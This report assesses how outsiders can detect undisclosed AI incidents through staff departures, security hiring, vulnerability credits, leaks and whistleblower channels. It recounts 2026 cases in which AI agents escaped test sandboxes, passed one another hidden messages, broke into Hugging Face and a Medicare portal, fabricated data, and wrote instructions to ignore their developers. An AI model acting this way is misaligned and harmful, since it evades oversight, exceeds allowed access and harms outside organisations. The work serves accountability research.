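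Such a non-disparagement agreement suppresses the clearest warnings and also makes silence less informative. If 10% of safety departures follow from an undisclosed incident, and half of the people involved would say so when free to, someone who leaves without mentioning an incident has about a 5% chance of having left because of one. If agreements mean that only one in twenty of them speaks out, that chance rises to about 9.5%, almost the same as the 10% for all safety departures. These numbers are illustrative, but the effect doesn't depend on them.

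Confidentiality agreements prohibit employees from disclosing a company's private information, even when they are free to criticise the company. A researcher who quits over a secret incident may therefore speak only about culture, haste or lack of resources, or may illustrate the complaint with an incident that is already public. Someone with a general objection to the company's policy would speak the same way. A stated policy reason lowers the probability of a hidden incident, but by less than it would if departing staff could talk about everything they had seen.

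The dismissals of October 2026 may have a similar effect on the employees who stayed. They saw the company dismiss three colleagues over sensitive information, so they have reason to be careful, whether or not the company was justified.

### Who left matters more than how many

Few people at a company will know about an incident it is keeping quiet. They most likely work in security, internal testing or agent monitoring, or are senior enough to receive the reports. Simply counting departures gives a sales executive's exit the same weight as that of the person who reviews escaped agents. Two unexplained exits from a ten-person monitoring team would be stronger evidence of an incident than twelve among executives.

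Senior people are more likely than junior staff to have heard about an incident and to take the blame for it, but they also get more offers from rivals, lose more power in reorganisations and attract more press coverage when they leave. At least one prominent safety leader left OpenAI in five of the ten quarters from April 2024 to September 2026, if Miles Brundage and Andrea Vallone are counted. Brundage, who led work on readiness for human-level AI, left in October 2024, and Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year later. If such exits are roughly that common without an incident, the likelihood ratio can't be much above 2. A realistic figure for a single unexplained exit is perhaps 1.5, which would raise a 5% probability of an incident to about 7%.

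The person's next step is also informative. A move to a competitor has an obvious explanation. Somebody who gives up money and leaves with no job lined up probably feels strongly, but that need not indicate an incident, since both Coxon and Kokotajlo did something like this over the general direction of the industry or their company. The sacrifice shows that the person is sincere, so outsiders should pay close attention to the person's stated reasons.

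Departures would be the strongest evidence of an incident if several people left the same security or monitoring team within weeks, without new jobs, a reorganisation or any explanation. A likelihood ratio of about 4 seems fair in that case, which would raise a 5% probability of an incident to 17%. None of the departures since 2023 clearly fits this description. If someone who left describes an incident, an observer can assess that account directly instead of counting departures.

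## Security hiring and other visible security work

An incident can lead a company to hire staff as well as lose them, because someone has to investigate what happened, fix the weakness and watch for further failures. Companies usually advertise their vacancies, so outsiders may see the hiring even when they know nothing about the incident.

### How an incident creates security work

The staff a developer needs after an incident depend on what went wrong. If an agent escaped from a sandbox, the developer may want investigators who can reconstruct its actions from logs and engineers who can build better monitoring. If an employee tried to steal model weights, the developer may want insider-risk staff, who look for signs that colleagues are misusing their access. A serious failure may also lead the company to replace its head of security or create a new senior post.

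OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face attack include regular automated security testing, more monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A company can staff this kind of work without advertising jobs by reassigning or retraining its own engineers, or by paying an outside firm. A company that wants to keep an incident quiet has a reason to prefer these options.

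### What happened to hiring after data breaches

The best evidence comes from ordinary companies that had data breaches. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) combined a register of US breaches with a database of about 200 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020. The sample contained 1,435 organisations with a recorded breach and 87,628 without one.

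The study compared each breached organisation's job advertisements in the six months before it announced the breach with those in the six months after. It then subtracted the change over the same period at organisations without a breach. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all organisations, such as a general rise in demand for security staff.

After a breach, the chance that an organisation advertised at least one security job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points. The rise was 3.6 points for hacks and card fraud, while the loss of paper files or laptops had no statistically significant effect. There was no clear change until the third month after the announcement.

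These effects are small. Over the whole period, the breached organisations advertised a security job in about 25% of months. If 25% is the normal rate, even the 3.6-point rise gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.14 (28.6 ÷ 25). That would raise an observer's probability of an incident from 5% to 5.7%.

The response to a breach looks larger in raw counts of security job advertisements than in their share of all advertisements. The average number of security advertisements rose by 31% after a breach, but the number of all advertisements rose by 26%, so security's share rose only from 2.26% to 2.35%. These averages have no comparison group, but they show that an observer could easily mistake a company's general growth for a security response.

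The jobs were all ones that companies also advertise in ordinary times. Bana and colleagues found more advertisements for security analysts, systems analysts, and database and network administrators. An earlier paper from the same project, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021), found strong demand for people to manage and develop security strategy.

### Why hidden incidents are harder to detect this way

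The study covered only breaches that the organisations had announced. It found that companies hire after a public breach, but this doesn't establish that hiring can reveal a secret one.

Bana and colleagues found no significant rise in security job advertisements in the months before organisations announced a breach. This is the closest available test of whether undisclosed breaches lead to hiring, because some of the organisations already knew about the breach by then. However, nearly every US state required organisations to announce a breach within 60 days, so few can have kept one undisclosed for long. A company that did so for a year might still start to hire security staff.

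Publicity also seems to drive much of the hiring response. The chance of a security job advertisement rose by 6.6 percentage points after breaches with heavy news coverage, but only slightly after those with light coverage. An undisclosed incident gets no coverage, so the smaller increase is probably the better estimate of its effect. However, the comparison group must include some organisations whose breaches never came to light. If those organisations hired too, the study understates the effect.

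Even if the effect is real, the delay limits hiring's use as a signal. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack two days after it detected suspicious activity, too soon for any new vacancy to have served as a warning. Hiring could help outsiders detect an incident only if the company concealed it for several months.

### A better measure than counting advertisements

A large AI developer probably has security vacancies every month, so having some is not evidence of an incident. Their number also rises for ordinary reasons, as the company grows, its models become more valuable to thieves, and it needs staff to keep promises such as Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against the theft of model weights. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had expanded its security staff and restricted access to sensitive work after accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying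 its models. An outsider who counted only vacancies could have mistaken this for a response to an internal incident.

A better measure is the share of a company's new job advertisements that are for security roles. Because companies take down old advertisements, an observer would save the careers page regularly, counting each position once even if the company reposts it. The observer would then compare the latest share with the company's own past and with the change at its rivals. If one developer's share rises from 5% to 8% while its rivals' share rises from 5% to 7%, only one percentage point of the increase needs an explanation specific to that developer.

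Small numbers make even this measure noisy. Suppose a developer posts 400 new job advertisements a quarter, of which 20 are normally for security jobs. A shift in share as large as the one that followed the data breaches would add about one security advertisement. If an incident led the developer to post five more, for a total of 25, the increase would still be hard to distinguish from chance, which would produce 25 or more in about 15% of ordinary quarters.

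An observer could instead wait for a quarterly total of at least 29 advertisements, which would occur by chance in 3% of ordinary quarters. If an incident adds five advertisements on average, the total would reach 29 in about 24% of quarters with an incident, so the likelihood ratio would be nearly 8. But companies also create teams all at once for other reasons. If that alone pushes the total to 29 or more in another 10% of quarters, with or without an incident, the ratio falls to about 2.4, which would raise a 5% probability of an incident to 11%.

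Comparing a developer with its rivals works badly after an incident becomes public, because every developer then has a reason to strengthen its security. For example, if they all hired security staff after OpenAI's disclosure in July, a developer with a separate, undisclosed incident would not have stood out.

### What the wording can reveal

The text of job advertisements may be more informative than their number. *In Silicon Valley, human capital trumps intellectual capital* (Tran, 2024) describes research by Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason University, on the trade-off companies face between attracting the right candidates and keeping their plans private. Cao argues that companies in highly competitive markets are more likely to post specific requirements. AI developers compete fiercely for staff, so their advertisements may contain details that their press releases leave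 out.

A job advertisement is most suspicious when it describes a particular failure before the public knows that such failures happen. For example, an advertisement in early June 2026 for someone to investigate agents that had reached the internet from a sealed test environment would have been striking. The same advertisement in August would have meant little, because by then developers had read about the Hugging Face attack. Advertisements for insider-risk investigators are always weak evidence, because a company that has promised to protect its model weights needs such investigators whether or not anyone has tried to steal the weights.

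A company can also advertise a job and never fill it, so *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of privacy jobs, treats postings as signals from an institution rather than a measure of employment. Unfilled jobs are less of a problem for someone looking for an incident, because the posting still shows what the company wanted.

A likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2.5 seems reasonable for an unexplained jump in one developer's share of security vacancies. Job-ad wording that describes a failure not yet known to the public might justify a ratio of 3 or more. These are guesses, because the breach research measured neither signal.

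### Appointments and outside contracts

A new head of security attracts more attention than an advertisement for an engineer, but may only be replacing someone who left for another company. If an observer has already counted that departure as a signal, the replacement adds almost no further evidence. A newly created post is more informative, particularly if the company doesn't explain why it needs one.

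Contracts with security firms are hard to interpret too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced on 22 June that the company was working with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and repair flaws in open-source software, with the stated purpose of helping the volunteers and companies that maintain it. The public heard about this arrangement because OpenAI wanted to promote it. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike after the Hugging Face attack to validate its key findings, and disclosed this in its report on the attack, which was already public. Companies have good reason to publicise contracts that make them look generous and to keep quiet about those that follow a failure, so most of the contracts outsiders can see are not signs of an undisclosed incident.

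### Credit for finding software flaws

People who find a security flaw in a company's software usually report it privately, wait for a fix and then receive public credit. The flaw gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue, and its entry often names the finder and their employer. A developer that learns of a flaw through an internal incident may therefore appear in the catalogue as the finder, even if it hasn't disclosed the incident.

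OpenAI's flaw reports to the software maker JFrog are a useful test of this kind of signal. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI privately reported a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and distributes software packages, after an episode that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Three weeks later, the developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff. OpenAI may have reported some of these after 6 July.

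| Date in 2026 | Event | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to JFrog | Nothing |
| 15 July | JFrog releases a security patch | The patch, without a CVE number for the flaw |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face attack | The disclosure, which did not name Artifactory |
| 22–23 July | JFrog reserves CVE numbers for several flaws | Nothing about the flaws or their finders |
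| 27 July | JFrog releases version 7.161.15 and publishes the flaws | The credits, and JFrog's confirmation of OpenAI's report |
| 28 July | OpenAI names Artifactory publicly | The connection, from OpenAI itself |

OpenAI's credits for finding eight of the flaws fixed in JFrog's Artifactory appeared too late to warn anyone. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* dates version 7.161.15 to 27 July and lists nine flaws it fixes. MITRE's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), the catalogue entry for one of them, names an OpenAI employee as the finder. JFrog reserved the entry's number on 23 July and published the entry on 27 July. NIST's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same publication date for another of the nine. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65922* credits the remaining flaw to a researcher at the firm Oligo Security.

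JFrog's Artifactory patch of 15 July was the only possible clue before OpenAI's disclosure. Its release notes now list a flaw in how Artifactory checks access tokens, but JFrog reserved the flaw's CVE number only on 22 July, according to OpenCVE's *Potential privilege escalation to JFrog administrator privileges* (2026), so it must have added the number to the notes later. Even if the original notes described the flaw in words, a reader would have needed a reason to connect it with OpenAI. JFrog also released five updates to that release series between 8 and 27 July, so another patch was not unusual. OpenAI didn't publicly name Artifactory until 28 July, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

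Even if an outsider had seen the credits earlier, there would still have been an innocent explanation for them. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets out a policy of reporting flaws the company finds in other people's software, including those found through internal use. JFrog wrote in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that it had worked with OpenAI's security teams before and that crediting researchers was part of that work. Further credits followed, including one on 12 August recorded in Lutra Security's *Private Release Bundle versions may be disclosed under specific configurations* (2026).

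AI models have become good at finding flaws, so a single credit to a developer's staff for finding one probably justifies a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, enough to raise a 5% probability to 6%. Several credits together, for a product the developer is known to run in-house, might justify a ratio of 2. Such credits would be most useful if the developer stayed silent for longer than the software maker took to publish the fix, about three weeks in this case.

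The CVE catalogue is a better source for outsiders than the release notes. By mid-September, JFrog had moved its detailed notes for Artifactory behind a customer login. On 26 October, it announced fixes for several serious flaws but withheld the details until it had finished reviewing what to disclose.

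## Leaked and public accounts from employees

An employee may have seen the incident itself. If that employee describes it, outsiders don't have to infer it from the company's behaviour, as they would with a job advertisement or a software credit, but they still have to judge whether the account is true and complete.

Suppose, for illustration, that an employee publicly describes 5% of severe undisclosed incidents within the quarter, and that a specific but false account appears in 0.1% of quarters without an incident. The likelihood ratio is then 50, far higher than for any of the earlier signals. By Bayes' rule, such an account raises the probability of an incident from 5% to 72%. Hearing nothing from employees lowers it only from 5% to 4.8%, because 95% of incidents would produce no account.

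Few public accounts are specific. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of advanced AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint to *The New York Times*. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories said confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking freely, and Platformer thought this might be why the charges felt thin. The letter showed that some staff were worried, but not whether anything had gone wrong.

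### How to test an account

An observer should first ask how the source knows. Someone who read an agent's logs can describe what it did, while someone who heard about it from a colleague may have the story slightly wrong. Journalists often call both kinds of source "familiar with the matter", so an observer can't tell from that phrase which kind a source is.

Documents help because they don't depend on anyone's memory, though a source can choose which ones to show. A second source helps only if that person learned of the event independently of the first.

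Specific dates and names make an account easier to disprove, so someone who is inventing or guessing has a reason to leave them out. Motive is less decisive, because a dismissed employee with a grievance may still be telling the truth. However, an observer should give more weight to the facts in such an account than to the judgements.

When a company answers an employee's specific claim with only a general statement about its commitment to safety, the claim becomes slightly more credible, because a company that can truthfully deny a specific claim usually will. This inference is weak during an investigation, because lawyers may forbid a detailed answer.

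No study has measured how well these tests work on accounts from AI developers' employees. As a rough guess, a general complaint about safety culture has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5, which would raise a 5% probability of an incident to at most 7%. An anonymous, second-hand account of a specific incident might justify a ratio of 5, which would raise the same 5% to 21%. A first-hand account with documents might justify a ratio of 20 or more, which would raise it to at least 51%.

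### The warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried part of the report, executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no security measures.

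This account passes most of the tests. The sources described their own emails, which the reporters saw. The employees took a risk by speaking without permission, though they also had an interest in showing that they had been right. The date is the vaguest detail, and it matters because OpenAI staff noticed models getting out of their sandbox in late May. A warning sent in March would have been a prediction, but one sent at the end of May could have been a reaction to the escapes.

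*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) retells the story in Chinese at greater length. In it, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri does not dispute the emails. He replies that the company takes every report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster.

The retelling also includes complaints from outside researchers. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way to read all of the staff's messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. OpenAI first objected to how Hacktron ran its test, but OpenAI's head of information security later apologised, and the company paid a $6,500 reward. Hacktron's experience is independent of the two employees, but it supports a different claim, that OpenAI handled security reports badly. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack better supports the complaint about monitoring, because an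 alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

The employees' account is therefore probably true, but it could not have warned the public because it appeared ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. After an incident, reporters look for people who predicted it, and at a large company they will usually find some. Nobody outside OpenAI and its rivals knows how many similar emails their executives received in quarters when nothing went wrong.

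Another such report followed the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom federal agents had charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Three weeks later, Reuters reported that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. It cited five people, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. If any of the five also spoke to *The New York Times*, the two reports are not fully independent.

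According to one source in the Reuters report, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure, a change that would not have shown up on a careers page.

If the employees' emails had leaked in the spring, they would have revealed a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring, not an incident. Suppose that one developer in four monitors its tests poorly, and that severe incidents are twice as common at those developers as at the others. If the average rate is 5% a quarter, it is 8% at developers with poor monitoring and 4% elsewhere. An observer who believed the emails would therefore have had reason to raise the estimated base rate for OpenAI from 5% to 8%.

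A company with poor monitoring is also less likely to notice its own incidents, and so less likely to react to them. Someone who believed the emails should have expected more incidents at OpenAI but less warning of them from the other signals.

### The intrusion of 2023

An earlier leak revealed an incident that OpenAI had kept from the public. Early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed its technology. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public learned of it in July 2024 from a *New York Times* report, which The Star carried as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

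According to the newspaper's two anonymous sources, executives stayed quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also thought the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign state, so they did not see a threat to national security.

The sources gave the month of the meeting and described what the hacker had and hadn't reached. Aschenbrenner, who had written to the board about security after the breach, had recently alluded to the breach on a podcast. His remark was partial confirmation from a named person, but it didn't include the details. OpenAI's spokesperson disputed many of Aschenbrenner's claims about the company but did not deny the breach in the reply the newspaper printed.

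OpenAI's staff kept this breach secret from the press for about 15 months. If 300 people heard about it (an invented figure) and each was equally likely to talk in any month, an average wait of 15 months would imply that each person had about a 0.02% chance of talking in a given month. At that rate, an incident known to only ten people would have less than a 3% chance of leaking within a year. One case can't establish the true rate, and employees may be more willing to talk about something more dangerous. Still, silence from a company's employees is only weak evidence that it has had no incident.

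### How leaks mislead

The November 2023 reports that researchers had warned OpenAI's board about Q* had much weaker support. The original Reuters story, which RNZ carried as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), relied on two anonymous sources. Reuters had not seen the letter they described, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*.

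Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the existence of a project called Q* in an internal email after Reuters contacted the company. One of the sources said that the system could solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, but Reuters could not verify this, according to OODA Loop. This would have been a modest achievement, but the researchers were excited about what the method might lead to. Three years later, no evidence has emerged that Q* threatened humanity.

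An observer should assess each claim in a leak separately. The leak about OpenAI's project contained at least three: that the project existed, that researchers had sent the board a letter about it, and that it was dangerous. Readers could easily take OpenAI's confirmation that the project existed as confirmation that it was dangerous.

| Test | Emails about monitoring | Forum intrusion | Q* letter |
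|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The employees who wrote the emails | Two people "familiar with the incident" | Two people "familiar with the matter" |
| Documents | Reporters saw the emails | None mentioned | Reuters had not seen the letter |
| Other evidence | OpenAI's own account of the attack | Aschenbrenner's remark on a podcast | A source told The Verge there was no letter |
| Date given | "Months before" the attack | Early 2023, with a staff meeting in April | Before Altman's dismissal |
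| OpenAI's reply | General, with no denial | Disputed Aschenbrenner's other claims | Acknowledged the project internally |
| Undisclosed incident | None, only a weakness | Yes | None that has come to light |

A true account can also mislead by leaving something out. The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 never reached the systems where it builds and stores its models, but someone who heard only that a hacker had stolen the company's secrets might have assumed a model was among them.

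Other leaks are accurate but describe ordinary testing. Axios' anonymous sources gave a figure of tens of thousands of episodes, which included behaviour that companies had tried to provoke. An employee who finds a single transcript of an escape may not know that a colleague designed the test to cause one.

Some leaks have nothing to do with incidents. The Information published an article about supposed new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were dismissed in October 2026 and later denied, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they were the article's source. They wrote that it had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

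OpenAI said it had not dismissed the three for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on it. They were therefore unusually well placed to know about incidents, but they described no new ones in their letter. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because they were defending themselves against a charge of mishandling confidential information.

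### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Employees also expose wrongdoing in other industries, and researchers have counted how often. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The companies had more than $750 million in assets, according to Business Ethics (2010).

A 2007 version of the study by Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 19% of the frauds. Industry regulators revealed 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, 6%.

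Employees exposed frauds even though they usually had little to gain and often seemed to lose by it. Short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, had much stronger incentives but exposed frauds less often. Dyck and colleagues attributed this to employees' much better access to information about the fraud.

Financial rewards still made a difference. US law allows people who expose fraud against the government to sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Where employees could bring such a suit, they revealed more than twice the share of frauds that they did elsewhere.

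The finding about access should also apply to AI developers, because almost nobody outside a company can read its agents' logs. The finding about money probably applies less well. An agent's escape from a sandbox doesn't normally defraud the government, so an employee who reports it can't expect a share of recovered funds. Many AI incidents also break no law and end within days, so employees have a less clear reason to report them and less time to notice them than with fraud, which is illegal and may go on for years.

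The 19% figure also covers only frauds that came to light, so it is not the chance that an employee will expose a given incident. If half of all frauds remained hidden, employees revealed fewer than 10% of the total.

### Legal channels for reporting

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

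Whether an employee is legally protected also depends on the kind of danger they report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that SB 53 protects warnings about safety only if the risk meets the law's definition of catastrophic. The law separately protects employees who report that a developer has violated SB 53. But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack, so an employee who reported something similar to the state might not have been protected under it.

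SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. OpenAI already had one, the "Integrity Line" it opened in April 2024. OpenAI says its policy also recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. The two employees in the *New York Times* report went straight to executives, so their experience doesn't show whether the anonymous line works.

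In the European Union, people with a professional connection to a provider can write to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Officials can send further questions through the tool without learning the person's identity, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The AI Office should tell the person within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Before then, they had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

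The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI employees. Senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

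The federal bill would cover warnings about any "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety, even if no law had been broken. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of someone who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and told a government body about the risk. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that person.

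Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published figures on how many employees have used these channels. California's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027.

### Why a confidential report is worth more than a leak

A regulator or journalist can ask a source what they saw, whether others can confirm it and where the company keeps the evidence, but a newspaper reader can't. An employee who gives internal documents to a journalist may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. The same employee may have legal protection when giving those documents to a regulator, and can therefore give the regulator a fuller account.

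Suppose a report has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises the probability of an incident from 5% to 34%. The source says that a particular log exists. Such a log would turn up in 90% of cases where the report is true and 10% of cases where it is false. If a regulator obtains the log, the probability rises to 83%, and if the company shows that no such log exists, it falls to 5.5%. A newspaper reader cannot check for the log, so their estimate stays at 34%.

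Confidentiality also helps the regulator obtain the evidence. A news story alerts the company, which may start looking for the source before anyone has asked it to preserve its records. A regulator that receives several reports can try to find out whether the people who sent them learned of the event separately, which newspaper readers usually can't do with anonymous sources.

These advantages depend on the regulator acting on the report. The public can't see a confidential report, and neither can an organisation whose servers an agent has attacked. If officials take three months to respond, that organisation may keep using compromised systems, whereas a press report might have alerted it the same day.

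## What was visible before the incidents of 2026 became public

By December 2026, enough incidents had become public to check in retrospect whether signals had appeared before disclosure. This requires establishing when each incident happened, when somebody inside the company knew, when it became public and who revealed it, then looking for signals between the incident and its disclosure. Only signals that appeared after the company knew can be reactions to the incident, so an earlier delay or resignation is a coincidence.

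### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet from a closed test environment and leaving messages for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the agents' messages but decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

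On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, revoked credentials and resumed testing on 7 July, as CyberScoop reported. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after testing resumed.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI didn't know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

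On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network. It found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI then realised both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI named its own models on 21 July.

The disclosure gap was one day if measured from when OpenAI knew that its models had attacked Hugging Face, or about eight weeks if measured from the warning signs in late May.

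Even over the longer period, OpenAI did little that outsiders could have noticed. Nobody stopped the test in May or June. The July outage didn't affect customers, and the repairs took about three days, too little time to delay a model. OpenAI reported a software flaw to JFrog, but JFrog publicly credited OpenAI only after OpenAI's admission. The only notable signals were the departures of Joshua Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, and both were weak evidence.

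OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had then stopped the test, Hugging Face would have had no breach to announce, and the public might never have heard about the escape.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

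OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there saw the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September at the United Nations General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

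The public therefore learned of the breach after 97 days, which fall into three parts:

- for up to 55 days, OpenAI did not know about the breach;
- for at least 29 days, OpenAI knew but had not told the Australian government;
- for 13 days, Services Australia had OpenAI's email but the government had not made an announcement.

OpenAI's silence towards the government accounts for only about a third of the total. An outsider would have found no signs of a reaction in the first 55 days, because the company had nothing to react to.

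During the next 29 days, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra late, continued to lose executives and announced that it had paused some training. But outsiders already had explanations for all of this, including the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking abilities. A public incident can therefore mask a hidden one. Suppose that a developer recovering from a public incident delays its next model 80% of the time, and 85% of the time if it also has a second, undisclosed incident. A delay would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, raising a 5% probability of a second incident to 5.3%.

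OpenAI's own statements were a better clue. On 28 July, it updated its first account of the attack (OpenAI, 2026) to disclose that its review was finding a small number of other cases in which models had used exposed credentials, some of them from other tests. It had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. A careful reader could have expected more disclosures, though nothing in the update pointed to Australia.

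The Australian government did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its own portals. Five weeks after the breach, on 24 July, its cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about the Hugging Face attack. In September, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

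### Anthropic, Google and a shared testing company

Anthropic had the shortest gap between discovery and a full public account. It began its review on 23 July and took a day to find three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The fourth incident became public later.

Anthropic also reacted strongly, stopping all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review. But outsiders can't see whether a company is running such tests, and a week is too short for such a halt to delay a release or lead to new job advertisements.

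All three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. An Irregular spokesperson said that the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other developers' models, and that Irregular had notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

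Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test by Irregular in May. Google made sure the companies knew but did not tell the public. It confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google may have stayed silent partly because it did not see the incidents as serious. It told reporters that the model had caused no damage and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment (Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026)).

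During those seven or eight weeks, no known delay, policy change or hiring at Google pointed to the Gemini incidents. The best evidence came from other companies. Anthropic had named Irregular on 30 July, and Meta had also disclosed that one of its models breached an outside service during an Irregular test, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Irregular had published a report explaining that a fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain and that some test environments had been online by mistake.

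Anyone who knew that Google also used Irregular could have inferred from this shared cause that Google was more likely to have had an incident. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fault affected half of Irregular's customers, and that half of those affected disclosed an incident within seven weeks. A customer that was still silent after seven weeks would then have a one in three chance of having had an incident, much higher than the 10% or so that an unexplained delay could justify. The inference requires no visible reaction from the company, because the shared cause raises the base rate.

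### OpenAI's six reports of 16 September

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In one, a model invented earnings data it could not find. In another, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. An unreleased model also wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

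The six reports were an incomplete list. The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia the week before.
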